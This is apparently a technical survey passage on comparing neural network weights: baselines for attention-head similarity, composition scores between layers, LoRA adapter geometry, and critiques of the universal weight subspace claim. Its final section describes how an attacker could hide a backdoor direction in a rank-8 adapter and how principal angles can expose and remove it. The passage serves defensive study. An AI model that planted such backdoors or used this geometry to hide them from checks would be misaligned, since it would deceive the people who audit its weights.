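Step 5 needs random heads because weighting moves the two Gram baselines in opposite directions. For heads with 128 dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream, both baselines start at about 0.125. If the activations have an effective dimension of 20, the read baseline rises to about 0.84, for the reason given earlier. The write baseline falls to about 0.02, because each head sends those few directions to its own random part of the stream. A read score of 0.5 would then be far below chance, while a write score of 0.1 would be far above it.

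### What previous-token heads move

Bushnaq and colleagues made this comparison for layer 1 of their 67-million-parameter model, which has four layers numbered from 0. Of the layer's six heads, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and all the others except head 4 seem at least weakly involved in the same behaviour. Using the decomposition, they traced this behaviour to one rank-one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights, both of which extend across the heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This result does not show whether the heads carry the same information, perhaps as protection against noise, or different information.

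Compared with those of random heads, the read scores were the same or slightly lower, and the write scores were the same or slightly higher. The raw OV matrices were also about as similar as random ones, except that those of heads 1 and 2 were more similar, even though these heads write to quite different subspaces. Bushnaq and colleagues call the effects very weak and treat the results as only weak evidence that the heads read distinct information.

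Their heading overstates this result by describing the subspaces as non-overlapping. Six 128-dimensional subspaces could fit into a 768-dimensional stream without overlapping, but scores near chance mean that these do overlap, about as much as they would if each head's directions were chosen independently. The exception for heads 1 and 2 could also be very small in absolute terms. For unweighted matrices of this size, a raw cosine of 0.02 would be 15 standard deviations above chance, but a rescaled copy of one matrix would account for only 0.04% of the other's squared norm.

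The second behaviour Bushnaq and colleagues studied is attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. Here they weighted the matrices using only the 16% of tokens on which the relevant key piece matters. Again the heads did not read from very similar subspaces, though they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random heads would. Yet when the researchers listed the five pieces of the value weights that each head reads most strongly, two pieces appeared on all six lists. One responds to punctuation and symbols, and the other separates function words from content words. The ranking favours large pieces, which partly explains the repetition. But the lists also show that a subspace score reveals little about individual directions. If two heads share two directions out of 128 and are otherwise unrelated, their overlap rises by only about 0.01.

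Heads with unrelated weights can also have closely related activations. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted linear regressions that predict one head's activations from those of other heads, using about 30,000 tokens in each of three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. With five other heads as predictors, the regressions explained 76% of the variance in the average head's keys. If the activations entering a layer spanned only 100 dimensions, almost any head of rank 128 would preserve all of them, so a linear map could recover any other head's output from that head's output, even if the two heads' weights were unrelated.

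### Composition between layers

Heads in different layers can form a chain, in which an earlier head writes something to the residual stream and a later head reads it. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for such links in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers. The later head can use what it reads in its queries, keys or values, which gives three versions:

```
Query composition:  ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )
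Key composition:    ‖W_QK W_OV‖  / ( ‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖ )
Value composition:  ‖W_OV′ W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_OV′‖ ‖W_OV‖ )
```

W_OV belongs to the earlier head, and W_QK and W_OV′ belong to the later one. Squaring the numerator for key composition shows how the score relates to a Gram cosine:

```
‖W_QK W_OV‖² = tr( W_OVᵀ W_QKᵀ W_QK W_OV )
             = tr( (W_QKᵀW_QK) (W_OV W_OVᵀ) )
```

This is the inner product of the later head's read Gram matrix, on the key side, and the earlier head's write Gram matrix. A Gram cosine has the same numerator but divides by the norms of the two Gram matrices, while the squared composition score divides by their traces. Let r₁ and r₂ be the effective ranks of the two Gram matrices, each equal to (tr G)²/‖G‖². Then:

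```
(composition score)² = Gram cosine / √(r₁ r₂)
```

Under random rotations, the Gram cosine averages √(r₁r₂)/d_model, so the squared composition score averages 1/d_model. Unrelated heads therefore have a root-mean-square composition score of 1/√d_model, whatever their singular values. For a width of 768, this is 0.036.

The highest possible composition score varies between pairs of heads, even when all pairs share a baseline. It is 1 if each head has a single direction and the two match, but only 1/8 if each has 64 equally strong directions and these match perfectly. Ranking pairs by composition score therefore favours heads whose strength is concentrated in a few directions, so it helps to report the Gram cosine as well.

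Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, they found that most pairs composed much less than random matrices would. The clear exception was a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and feeds the keys of the second layer's induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. To do this, it needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, which the first-layer head supplies.

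They later found a bug in the code behind this diagram. To save time, their library had reordered the factors of a matrix product before taking the norm. Reordering of this kind is valid for a trace, because tr(AB) = tr(BA), but not for a norm. For example:

```
A = | 1  0 |     B = | 0  1 |     AB = | 0  1 |     BA = | 0  0 |
    | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |
```

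The corrected diagram kept the main link but showed more composition than before. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. There is a valid shortcut that uses only small matrices, and it applies the trace rule to the squared norm:

```python
def key_composition(W_Q, W_K, W_O, W_V):   # swap W_Q and W_K for queries
    # W_Q, W_K: later head; W_O, W_V: earlier head
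    QQ, KK, VV, M = W_Q @ W_Q.T, W_K @ W_K.T, W_V @ W_V.T, W_K @ W_O
    top = (M * (QQ @ M @ VV)).sum()
    return (top / ((QQ * KK).sum() * (VV * (W_O.T @ W_O)).sum())) ** 0.5
```

### One singular component at a time

The composition score works less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified the heads that complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed a book to". Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads pass this information on, and mover heads then attend less to Tom and copy Anna. Pairs of heads known to communicate did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen pairs.

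Merullo and colleagues therefore split one head of each pair into its 64 singular components and scored each component separately. If the earlier head is split, component i is σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and its strength σᵢ cancels out of the score, leaving ‖W_QK uᵢ‖/‖W_QK‖ for key composition. The squared score for the whole head is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by each component's share of the head's squared strength, so the full score can miss a link through a weak component. Suppose a component with 1% of the squared strength scores 0.3 and the rest of the head scores at the chance level of 0.036. The full score is then 0.047, which is hard to tell from chance.

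The separate scores were much clearer. One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with mover head 9.9. The largest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant component too, and a duplicate-token head had two.

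To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the best-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though one of the four heads had little effect. They also kept only one component in each inhibition head and deleted the other 63. Keeping the best-scoring components reduced the difference from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping those with the largest singular values reduced it to 0.04. The inhibition heads in this circuit therefore affect the mover head through weaker components, and a score dominated by large singular values would not detect the connection.

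Decomposition did not help when Merullo and colleagues tested a previous-token head and an induction head for key composition. No component stood out, although the original score had detected this kind of link in a small model. Models with rotary position encoding have no single QK matrix, so value composition can be computed cleanly for them, but query and key composition can't. In Pythia-160M, which uses this encoding, the researchers again found an inhibition head that communicates mainly through one component, and an induction head that feeds into it through value composition.

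Composition scores computed from weights also don't take the input into account. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split attention scores in GPT-2 small into one term for each singular component of the QK matrix. They found that a few terms, often only two or three, accounted for most of a score, and that the terms that mattered varied with the input. A composition score can therefore identify a channel that a later head could use, but not when the head uses it.

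Part of this sparsity comes from the rule for separating signal from noise, which discards the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and keeps the rest. If a head's 64 terms were independent random numbers, with a total one standard deviation above zero, this rule would keep only about four. The evidence that the components depend on the input doesn't rely on this count.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed a given head in GPT-2 small, using 100 sampled cases. A previous-token head appeared among the sources of an induction head in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 4, so the link that the component scores missed appears in this ranking. When layer 0 was included, two duplicate-token heads took the top two places. But they ranked just as high on control prompts with no repeated name, because they write at every position, so the paper does not count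 their rank as evidence for this task.

### The largest cosine alone

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, use a simpler measure of composition. They take the ten strongest write directions of the earlier head's OV matrix and the ten strongest key-side read directions of the later head's QK matrix. Their subspace matching score is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the subspaces that these two sets span.

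This score uses only the largest cosine, so it reaches 1 even if the subspaces share just one direction. Its baseline is also high. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have a largest cosine of about 0.2, although their overlap averages only 0.013. Song and colleagues report similar results when they average over the angles, so their use of the largest cosine is less of a concern.

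They pair it with a diagonal score, which is the average diagonal entry of W_QK W_OV minus the average of all entries, divided by the standard deviation of the entries. The average entry is usually close to zero, and the score then equals √d_model times the matrix cosine between the product and the identity matrix. The diagonal score therefore depends on how the two heads pair directions and with what sign. The composition score and the subspace matching score depend on neither, so they would be the same if the later head attended less to matching tokens instead of more.

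| Score | Typical value by chance | Highest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composition score | 0.036 | 0.125 if all strengths are equal, up to 1 otherwise |
| Subspace matching score, ten directions | 0.2 | 1 |
| Diagonal score | 0 ± 0.036 | 8 |

The values in the table are for GPT-2 small, with a width of 768 and heads of rank 64.

Song and colleagues first tracked both scores while training a two-layer model, with one head per layer, to copy repeated sequences. They tested it on longer repeats and a different distribution of tokens than those used in training. Around step 2,000, the test error fell abruptly, and both scores simultaneously rose from near their initial values.

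They then measured copying in pretrained models, including GPT-2 and several with 7 to 11 billion parameters, after two kinds of edit. In the first, they swapped QK matrices among induction heads, which only slightly lowered the probability of the correct token. Replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads lowered it a lot. In the second, they estimated a subspace shared by the induction heads' QK matrices, with 50 dimensions in GPT-2, and edited a quarter of all the model's heads. Accuracy fell slightly when they restricted these heads to that subspace and fell a lot when they removed the subspace from them.

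These experiments are stronger evidence than the alignment scores, because they change the weights and measure the effect. But Song and colleagues had first screened the heads by their diagonal scores, so the result applies to heads already known to fit together. It also doesn't imply that the exchanged QK matrices have a high matrix cosine, because they need to agree only on the directions that copying uses.

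### Matching sets of components

Decomposing a network gives thousands of pieces in no particular order. To compare two such sets, researchers often use the mean max cosine similarity. For each piece in the first set, one finds the highest cosine with any piece in the second, then averages these maxima:

```
MMCS(A, B) = average over a in A of  max over b in B of  cos(a, b)
```

Swapping A and B can change the result, and several pieces of A may have the same best match in B. A larger B also gives a higher score by chance, because each piece of A has more candidates.

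Bushnaq and colleagues used this measure for the comparison of two random seeds mentioned in the previous section. Their pieces are rank-one matrices, and the inner product of uvᵀ and pqᵀ is (u·p)(v·q), as shown earlier, so the cosine is a product too:

```
cos(uvᵀ, pqᵀ) = cos(u, p) × cos(v, q)
```

| What is matched | After training | At initialisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output directions, u | 0.48 | 0.126 |
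| Input directions, v | 0.52 | 0.130 |
| Whole pieces, uvᵀ | 0.28 | 0.012 |

The whole-piece score of 0.28 represents about the same level of agreement as the much higher values above it. A whole piece's cosine is the product of the cosines for its two directions, so two matches of 0.53 give 0.28. The product of the first two averages is 0.25, slightly below the whole-piece score. If the factor scores ignore sign, this means that pieces whose output direction recurs also tend to have an input direction that recurs. At initialisation, the whole-piece score is below the product of the averages, which is 0.016, because the best match for a random piece's output direction is rarely the best match for its input direction.

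Bushnaq and colleagues also scored transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a network's feed-forward layers. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output scored 0.81, and those trained on the model's final output scored 0.44. These scores are for vectors, so they are comparable with 0.48 and 0.52 but not with 0.28.

Both seeds decompose the same network, with the same weights and coordinates, so all the disagreement comes from the decomposition. Comparing the pieces of two different networks would therefore probably give a score of no more than about 0.28, even if the networks had learned exactly the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

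A best-match average also doesn't show whether one piece in the first set corresponds to several in the second. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by counting pieces with more than one match above 0.5. When they enlarged the set of transcoder features from about 4,000 to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller set had more than one match in the larger one. For their own method, the figure was 2.7% after an eightfold increase in capacity. They take this as evidence that their pieces don't split, but a method whose best matches average around 0.5 can pass this test easily, since many of its pieces may have no match above the threshold. Stronger evidence is that the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 at every capacity.

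### Heads in separately trained models

A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five things that "two models contain the same circuit" can mean: the components have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A cosine between weights is direct evidence only about the last. Recent studies of separately trained models have mostly tested the others, by comparing attention patterns, whose rows and columns are tokens and therefore mean the same thing in every model.

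Trott followed previous-token attention through training in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. It emerged after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly all of the models. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. That head's depth varied considerably more, both between seeds and between sizes.

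In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of individual heads. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, with 50 seeds for each variant of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 seeds for each 12-layer variant. For each prompt, they flattened each head's attention matrix into a vector and computed its cosine similarity with the vector for every head in the same layer of another seed. They averaged the similarities over 100 prompts, kept each head's best match, and averaged that best score over the other seeds.

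In a typical 8-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly. The drop was larger in models with more layers. Training with the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, made the heads considerably more stable than training with Adam. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

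These scores need a baseline, because attention weights are never negative and each row adds up to 1. Consider one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. On a prompt of T tokens, their cosine is:

```
√( (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T )
```

This baseline similarity is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the heads have nothing in common. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens, but a falling baseline would have the same effect. A lower baseline may also account for part of the dip in the middle layers. They found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, so almost any head there will have a good match in another seed.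 Comparing each best match with the head's average similarity to the rest of the other model's layer would separate stability from this redundancy.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests what attention heads do by removing them. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. With one seed, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. The model learned the task with all six seeds but used different heads each time.

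The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head numbers would likely differ even if all six seeds learned the same circuit. Only differences in layer, in how many heads are involved or in what the heads do would show that the circuits differ. Xu also found that small groups of three to six heads were necessary for induction in every other model tested, up to one with 7 billion parameters. But the three largest models scored only 1.0% to 4.8% on the synthetic test before any heads were removed, which leaves little room to measure a drop.

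To extend such a study to weights, one can let the attention patterns choose the pairs and the OV matrices supply the score:

1. Match the heads of the two models by their attention patterns on one set of prompts.
2. Bring the OV matrices into common coordinates, either through the token embeddings or with a rotation fitted to the residual streams.
3. Compute the data-weighted matrix cosine and the two Gram cosines for each matched pair.
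4. Compute the same scores for all the unmatched pairs in the same layers, as a baseline.

The matching does not use the OV weights directly, so choosing the best match does not inflate the scores the way picking the highest OV cosine would.

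## Comparing fine-tuning updates to one base model

Fine-tunes of one base model share coordinates, so a researcher can compare their weights without matching heads or fitting a rotation. The comparison works best when the training runs differ in only one respect. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, compares six losses used to train one model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning and two variants, one that filters out wrong answers and one that weights answers by reward, gave updates with cosines of at least 0.97 with one another. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights in an orthogonal subspace. It also reached 93.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, against 87–88% for the other losses.

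Nikolich and colleagues conclude that the first three losses produce the same update with different step sizes. That is slightly too strong, since at a cosine of 0.97 the best rescaling still leaves a 24% error. But the scores clearly separate the losses, and the difference in accuracy supports this. Other comparisons of fine-tunes are harder to interpret, because the score can reflect the base model or the random seed more than what the models learned.

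### Subtracting the base model

Full weights are a poor basis for comparing fine-tunes, because fine-tuning changes them so little. Let W be a base matrix, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be two updates whose norms are each a fraction ε of ‖W‖. If both have a cosine of 0 with W, then:

```
cos(W + Δ₁, W + Δ₂) = (1 + ε² cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)) / (1 + ε²)
```

For ε = 0.01, two identical updates score 1 and two exactly opposite updates score 0.9998, so the score barely distinguishes them. Subspace scores have the same problem. *CERSA* (2026) reports that fine-tuned and original weights overlap by more than 99.5%, but almost any light fine-tune would score about as high.

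Subtracting the base solves this, but rounding can distort the result. Many published models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Saving a fine-tuned model in this format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight, and slightly larger changes may round up to a full step. Higher-precision checkpoints are better if they exist. A LoRA adapter avoids the problem because its file holds the update itself.

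### The two factors of an adapter

A LoRA adapter stores its update as ΔW = BA, where A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. As with the factors inside an attention head, BR and R⁻¹A give the same product for any invertible r × r matrix R, so the product is the right thing to compare. Its cosine needs only r × r matrices:

```python
def lora_inner(a, b):              # each adapter is a pair (B, A)
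    return ((a[0].T @ b[0]) * (a[1] @ b[1].T)).sum()

def lora_cosine(a, b):
    return lora_inner(a, b) / (lora_inner(a, a) * lora_inner(b, b)) ** 0.5
```

Replacing the LoRA factors B and A with BM and M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, doesn't change the subspaces they span. As long as the update has rank r, the rows of A span its read subspace and the columns of B span its write subspace, so principal angles between these subspaces are well defined. The angles can still mislead because LoRA training usually starts with B set to zero and A filled with random numbers.

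Several researchers had noticed that the A matrices of adapters for different tasks look very similar. They took this as a sign of shared knowledge and designed methods in which all the adapters use the same A. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) tested this interpretation by varying the seed. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on classification and summarisation, then compared the adapters with a score based on principal angles.

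The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when the adapters started from the same seed, but adapters with different seeds had A matrices with little in common, even when they had learned the same task. The B matrices depended less on the seed. Ban and Ji also found that A barely changed between an early point in one adapter's training and the end. The similarity that earlier work had attributed to knowledge came mostly from the adapters' random initialization.

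They then tested which factor is more useful to share. Eight clients each trained an adapter on a different language task and pooled one of the two factors. Performance was measured by ROUGE-1, which scores word overlap with the reference answer. Pooling B gave an average score of 66.3 across the tasks, compared with 44.3 for pooling A.

The two factors behave differently because of their gradients. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero at the start because B is zero. The gradient for B is GAᵀ, so every column of B begins as a combination of the columns of G, whatever A contains. The training data therefore determine the adapter's possible output directions, while its input directions depend largely on the seed used to initialize A.

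### What two adapters with the same lesson would score

This dependence on the seed has a large effect on the cosine between whole updates. If A stays close to its random starting value and training takes plain gradient steps, B grows in proportion to GAᵀ, and the update in proportion to GAᵀA. The rows of a random A are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so AᵀA is nearly a multiple of P, the projection onto r random input directions. Each adapter's update therefore keeps only the part of the gradient in those r directions.

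For two adapters with gradients G₁ and G₂ and independent random projections P₁ and P₂:

```
E[P₁] = E[P₂] = (r/d_in) I
E[ tr((G₁P₁)ᵀ G₂P₂) ] = (r/d_in)² tr(G₁ᵀG₂)
E[ ‖G₁P₁‖² ] = (r/d_in) ‖G₁‖²,   and the same for G₂
cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) ≈ (r/d_in) cos(G₁, G₂)
```

*Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) derives a cosine similarity of r/d_in for two adapters that receive the same gradient, where r is the rank and d_in is the number of inputs. With a rank of 8 and 4,096 inputs, this is about 0.002, so two adapters that learned the same thing can look almost perpendicular.

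If both adapters instead start from the same A, their projections are equal, so the inner product contains r/d_in only once and the normalization cancels it. The cosine of the updates is then roughly the cosine of the gradients.

| Two rank-8 adapters with 4,096 inputs | Expected cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated gradients | 0 |
| Same gradient, different random A | 0.002 |
| Same gradient, same A | 1 |

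Adapters trained for comparison should therefore all start from the same initial A. The read subspaces will then match by construction, so their overlap is no longer a finding. The score for a single matrix can also be noisy, because it depends on only r input directions. If the gradients have very low rank, the error can be about 1/√r, or 0.35 for r = 8, but averaging over a few hundred matrices makes it small.

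The value r/d_in is only a reference point. The cosine between two adapters can rise well above it if training moves their A matrices towards the same inputs.

### One adapter for each of 150 articles

Pulici and colleagues measured how far the cosines between real adapters exceed the reference. They trained 150 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on one Wikipedia article and eight questions with answers. The articles came from six domains, such as law and biology, with 25 articles per domain. They computed the cosine separately for each of the model's 224 adapted matrices and averaged the results, so that matrices with large updates would not dominate.

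Over all 11,175 pairs of adapters, the mean cosine was 0.0066, and every pair fell between 0.004 and 0.013. Independent random updates would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.00002. The same-gradient reference, averaged over the 224 matrices, is 0.0018, so the adapters' mean was nearly four times as high. Pulici and colleagues infer that the adapters' A matrices had moved towards shared input directions, which fits with training that used each example about a thousand times. The reference is only approximate here, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight.

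The write subspaces depart more clearly from chance. Pulici and colleagues report a score of 0.155, three times the 0.051 for random subspaces. Their score is the square root of the subspace overlap used here. The average overlap itself is at least 0.024, more than seven times the chance value of about 0.003.

Though small, these scores contained a lot of information about the articles. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours in weight space came from its own domain, compared with 16% by chance. In three other language models, the figure was between 82% and 91%. Clustering also found groups that the domain labels didn't mark, separating economics articles on central banking and inflation from those on game theory and market structure.

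All this structure comes from tiny differences in cosine. The distance that Pulici and colleagues use depends only on the average cosine, and would be 21.17 for perpendicular updates. The average cosines are between 0.004 and 0.013, so every pair of adapters is between 21.03 and 21.12 apart. A researcher who looked only at the size of the scores would conclude that the adapters were unrelated.

To find out whether the adapter weights reflected the text or the questions, Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on one article's text and another article's questions. The distances between these adapters correlated with the similarity of the texts (0.217) and hardly at all with the similarity of the articles the questions came from (0.033). This is to be expected, because the loss covered every token of the training string and most of those tokens were article text.

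A mistake in an earlier run shows that this geometry can be a poor indicator of whether training worked. A software default had cut each training string to 1,024 tokens. The article came first, so for 44% of the documents the cut removed every answer. Adapters trained with the article answered questions about it worse than adapters trained on the questions alone, and fixing the error reversed this result. Yet the correlation between distances in weight space and distances in meaning changed only from 0.261 with the error to 0.242 without it.

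### Nearest neighbours that don't share facts

If an adapter's weights encode the text it was trained on, its nearest neighbour might work as a substitute. Pulici and colleagues tested this with 30 articles and a bank of 120 adapters trained on other articles. For each of the 30, they used the bank adapter closest to the article's own adapter to answer questions about the article.

They scored each adapter on an open-book test, with the article in the prompt, and on a cloze test. In the cloze test, the model must fill in a blank in a sentence without seeing the article, so the fact must be in its weights.

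| Adapter | Open-book score | Facts recalled in the cloze test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.510 | 0.422 |
| Random from the bank | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| Nearest by text embedding | 0.757 | 0.414 |
| Nearest in weight space | 0.726 | 0.435 |
| The article's own | 0.818 | 0.507 |

The nearest adapter came from the right domain for 26 of the 30 articles, but its advantage over a random adapter in recalling facts was only 0.020 (95% interval −0.038 to 0.075). An article's own adapter beat a random one by 0.091, so the interval is consistent with the nearest adapter having up to about four fifths of that advantage. With 30 articles and three facts each, even an article's own adapter did not clearly beat the base model, although it did across all 150 articles.

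The result therefore doesn't show that nearest neighbours are useless. The test measures whether one adapter can replace another, which requires more than a similar subject. An adapter trained on an article about inflation is unlikely to contain the dates and names in an article about central banks, so it would be surprising if nearest neighbours did much better.

The finding in the open-book column is more robust. In larger collections, a random adapter from outside the collection gave 82% of the gain from an article's own adapter on the open-book test, but only 2% on the cloze test. Every adapter had learned a general ability to extract answers from a text in the training format, and this ability accounted for most of the open-book gain. The adapters' updates are nearly perpendicular but have largely the same effect on open-book answers, so a low cosine between two updates is poor evidence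 that they do different things.

Adapters with low cosine similarity can still lose performance when averaged. In an average of N perpendicular updates of equal size, each update keeps 1/N of its strength, while the others add up to √(N − 1)/N times the size of one update. With 16 adapters, the adapter for a given article is about a quarter as strong as the other 15 combined. When Pulici and colleagues merged the adapters of 16 or more articles, the result kept 87–89% of the open-book gain but only 12–16% of the cloze gain. A single adapter trained on all the articles together kept 94% of the cloze gain.

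### The universal subspace claim

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a much broader claim about shared directions. They argue that networks of the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their data or initialisation. Their evidence comes from more than 1,200 models. For each layer, the method has four steps:

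1. Collect the weights of that layer from all the models and treat their rows or columns as one large set of vectors.
2. Subtract the average vector.
3. Find the principal directions of the set, and keep the few that explain most of the variance.
4. Project each model's weights onto these directions and test whether the rebuilt model still works.

"Shared" here means that a few directions explain most of the variance in the pooled vectors. This does not require every pair of models to have a high overlap, and its implications depend on where the models came from.

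| Models | Common starting point | What was pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 Mistral-7B adapters | One base model | The factors A and B, separately |
| 50 Llama 3 8B models | Fine-tunes of one model family | Full weights |
| About 500 vision transformers | Uncontrolled, but many carry the name of one public checkpoint | Full weights |
| 177 GPT-2 models | Mostly fine-tunes | Full weights |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | None | Small convolution kernels |
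| 20 generators of 3D shapes | None | Full weights |

Critics object that such subspaces are universal only among descendants of one base model, and that fine-tunes of one model are almost bound to resemble each other. Defenders reply that 500 updates could have pointed in 500 perpendicular directions, so it is informative if they don't. This is a reasonable argument about the adapters, whose updates exclude the base, but not about the full weights, which include it.

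The reason is that the method's second step subtracts an average vector with one value per feature, not one per weight, which leaves most of the base model in place. Fifty fine-tunes of Llama 3 are therefore close to fifty copies of the same matrix, and their principal directions are mostly that matrix's own. Fifty exact copies would appear to share a subspace perfectly. Subtracting the average model instead would remove the base, as Kaushik and colleagues note when they list how their algorithm departs from their theory.

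They also used 16 directions per layer from the subspace to rebuild five vision transformers that had not contributed to it, and accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. Showing that this result depends on universality would require repeating the test with directions from a single base checkpoint, because if those worked as well, pooling 500 models would have added nothing.

The adapters are a better test, but a shared random seed could explain part of the result. Kaushik and colleagues report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information in the 500 Mistral adapters, each of which has rank 16. If all 500 had started from the same A and barely changed it, as in Ban and Ji's experiment, the pooled A matrices would show the same pattern. Repeating the analysis on the adapters' initial A matrices would show whether the shared starting point explains it. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge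 that the factors are not unique, so their analysis describes the stored factors and not the update, and they suggest analyzing the product of the factors as an alternative.

B starts at zero, so a shared seed can't explain a low-dimensional structure in it. The best evidence that such structure is useful comes from nine tasks left out of the pool. Their adapters had an average score of 73.7. After these adapters were projected onto directions from those in the pool, the average was 55.8 with a pool of 50, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. This is good evidence that adapters for different tasks reuse directions. But 50 adapters supply 800 vectors for each factor, which should be enough to find 16 dominant directions, so the improvement with larger pools suggests that the tasks need more than 16.

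The document adapters support the same conclusion. If 8-dimensional subspaces were chosen at random within a shared K-dimensional space, their average overlap would be 8/K, so an overlap of 0.024 corresponds to a K of about 330. That is small compared with the 4,096 output dimensions of many of these matrices, but much larger than 16. The comparison is rough because it involves a different base model and weights weak and strong directions equally.

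Kaushik and colleagues compare their variance curves with an "independent subspaces reference", the result expected if every model learns its own directions. Models with a common ancestor would beat this baseline even if their training had nothing in common. As a second control, they rebuilt models from the directions left over after the strongest ones, and performance dropped sharply. This confirms that the strongest directions matter most, but the same would probably be true of directions taken from one model alone.

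Kaushik and colleagues make a stronger claim on their project page, suggesting that architecture determines the geometry more than data does. The October 2026 version of the paper treats its theory as conditional and universality as an empirical question. Its experiments on models trained from scratch come closest to answering the critics, because a shared base model can't explain those results.

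Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of the nine ResNet-50 classifiers, each from directions that explained 80% of the variance in the other eight. The mean accuracy of the five fell from 81.0% to 77.9%. But the pooled vectors were single kernels, which have only nine entries in a 3 × 3 convolution. Of the 52 convolutions after ResNet-50's first layer, 36 are 1 × 1. Their kernels are single numbers, so the projection can't remove anything from them. The experiment shows that separately trained networks use similar small spatial patterns, but it doesn't show whether they combine their channels in similar ways.

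A test on 20 StyleGAN2 image generators also used 3 × 3 kernels. The reported similarity between the rebuilt images and the originals was about 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 10% of the full range, though Kaushik and colleagues describe the images as remarkably close.

The 20 shape generators are the most relevant case because they started from random weights and the analysis used whole matrices. Rebuilding them from the shared subspace increased the average distance between generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087. The subspace was computed from a set that included the model being rebuilt, and keeping 95% of the variance may require a large share of the available directions. The experiments support shared directions among adapters of one base model much more strongly than they support a subspace that networks reach from any starting point.

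### Directions that a backdoor adds

Even when two adapters share most of their directions, the ones they don't share can matter more. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to a clean rank-8 adapter by replacing one of its eight pieces. The seven unchanged pieces each have strength 1. The replaced piece has strength 0.1, as does the backdoor piece, whose input and output directions are perpendicular to those of all eight original pieces. The matrix cosine between the two updates is 7/7.01, or 0.999, so they look nearly identical. But only seven of the principal angles between the write subspaces are 0°. The eighth is 90°, and the corresponding principal vector in the altered adapter is the backdoor's output direction.

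The same calculation that gives the angles also gives these vectors:

```python
def unmatched_directions(Q_clean, Q_suspect):
    _, cosines, Zt = np.linalg.svd(Q_clean.T @ Q_suspect)
    return cosines, Q_suspect @ Zt.T     # the worst-matched direction is last
```

A direction at 90° might carry the backdoor, but it could also belong to a harmless new skill or be noise, since the weakest directions of an update are the least stable. To test a direction u, one can replace the update ΔW with (I − uuᵀ)ΔW, which removes everything the adapter writes along u. If u carries the backdoor, the trigger should stop working while ordinary performance stays the same. The test requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

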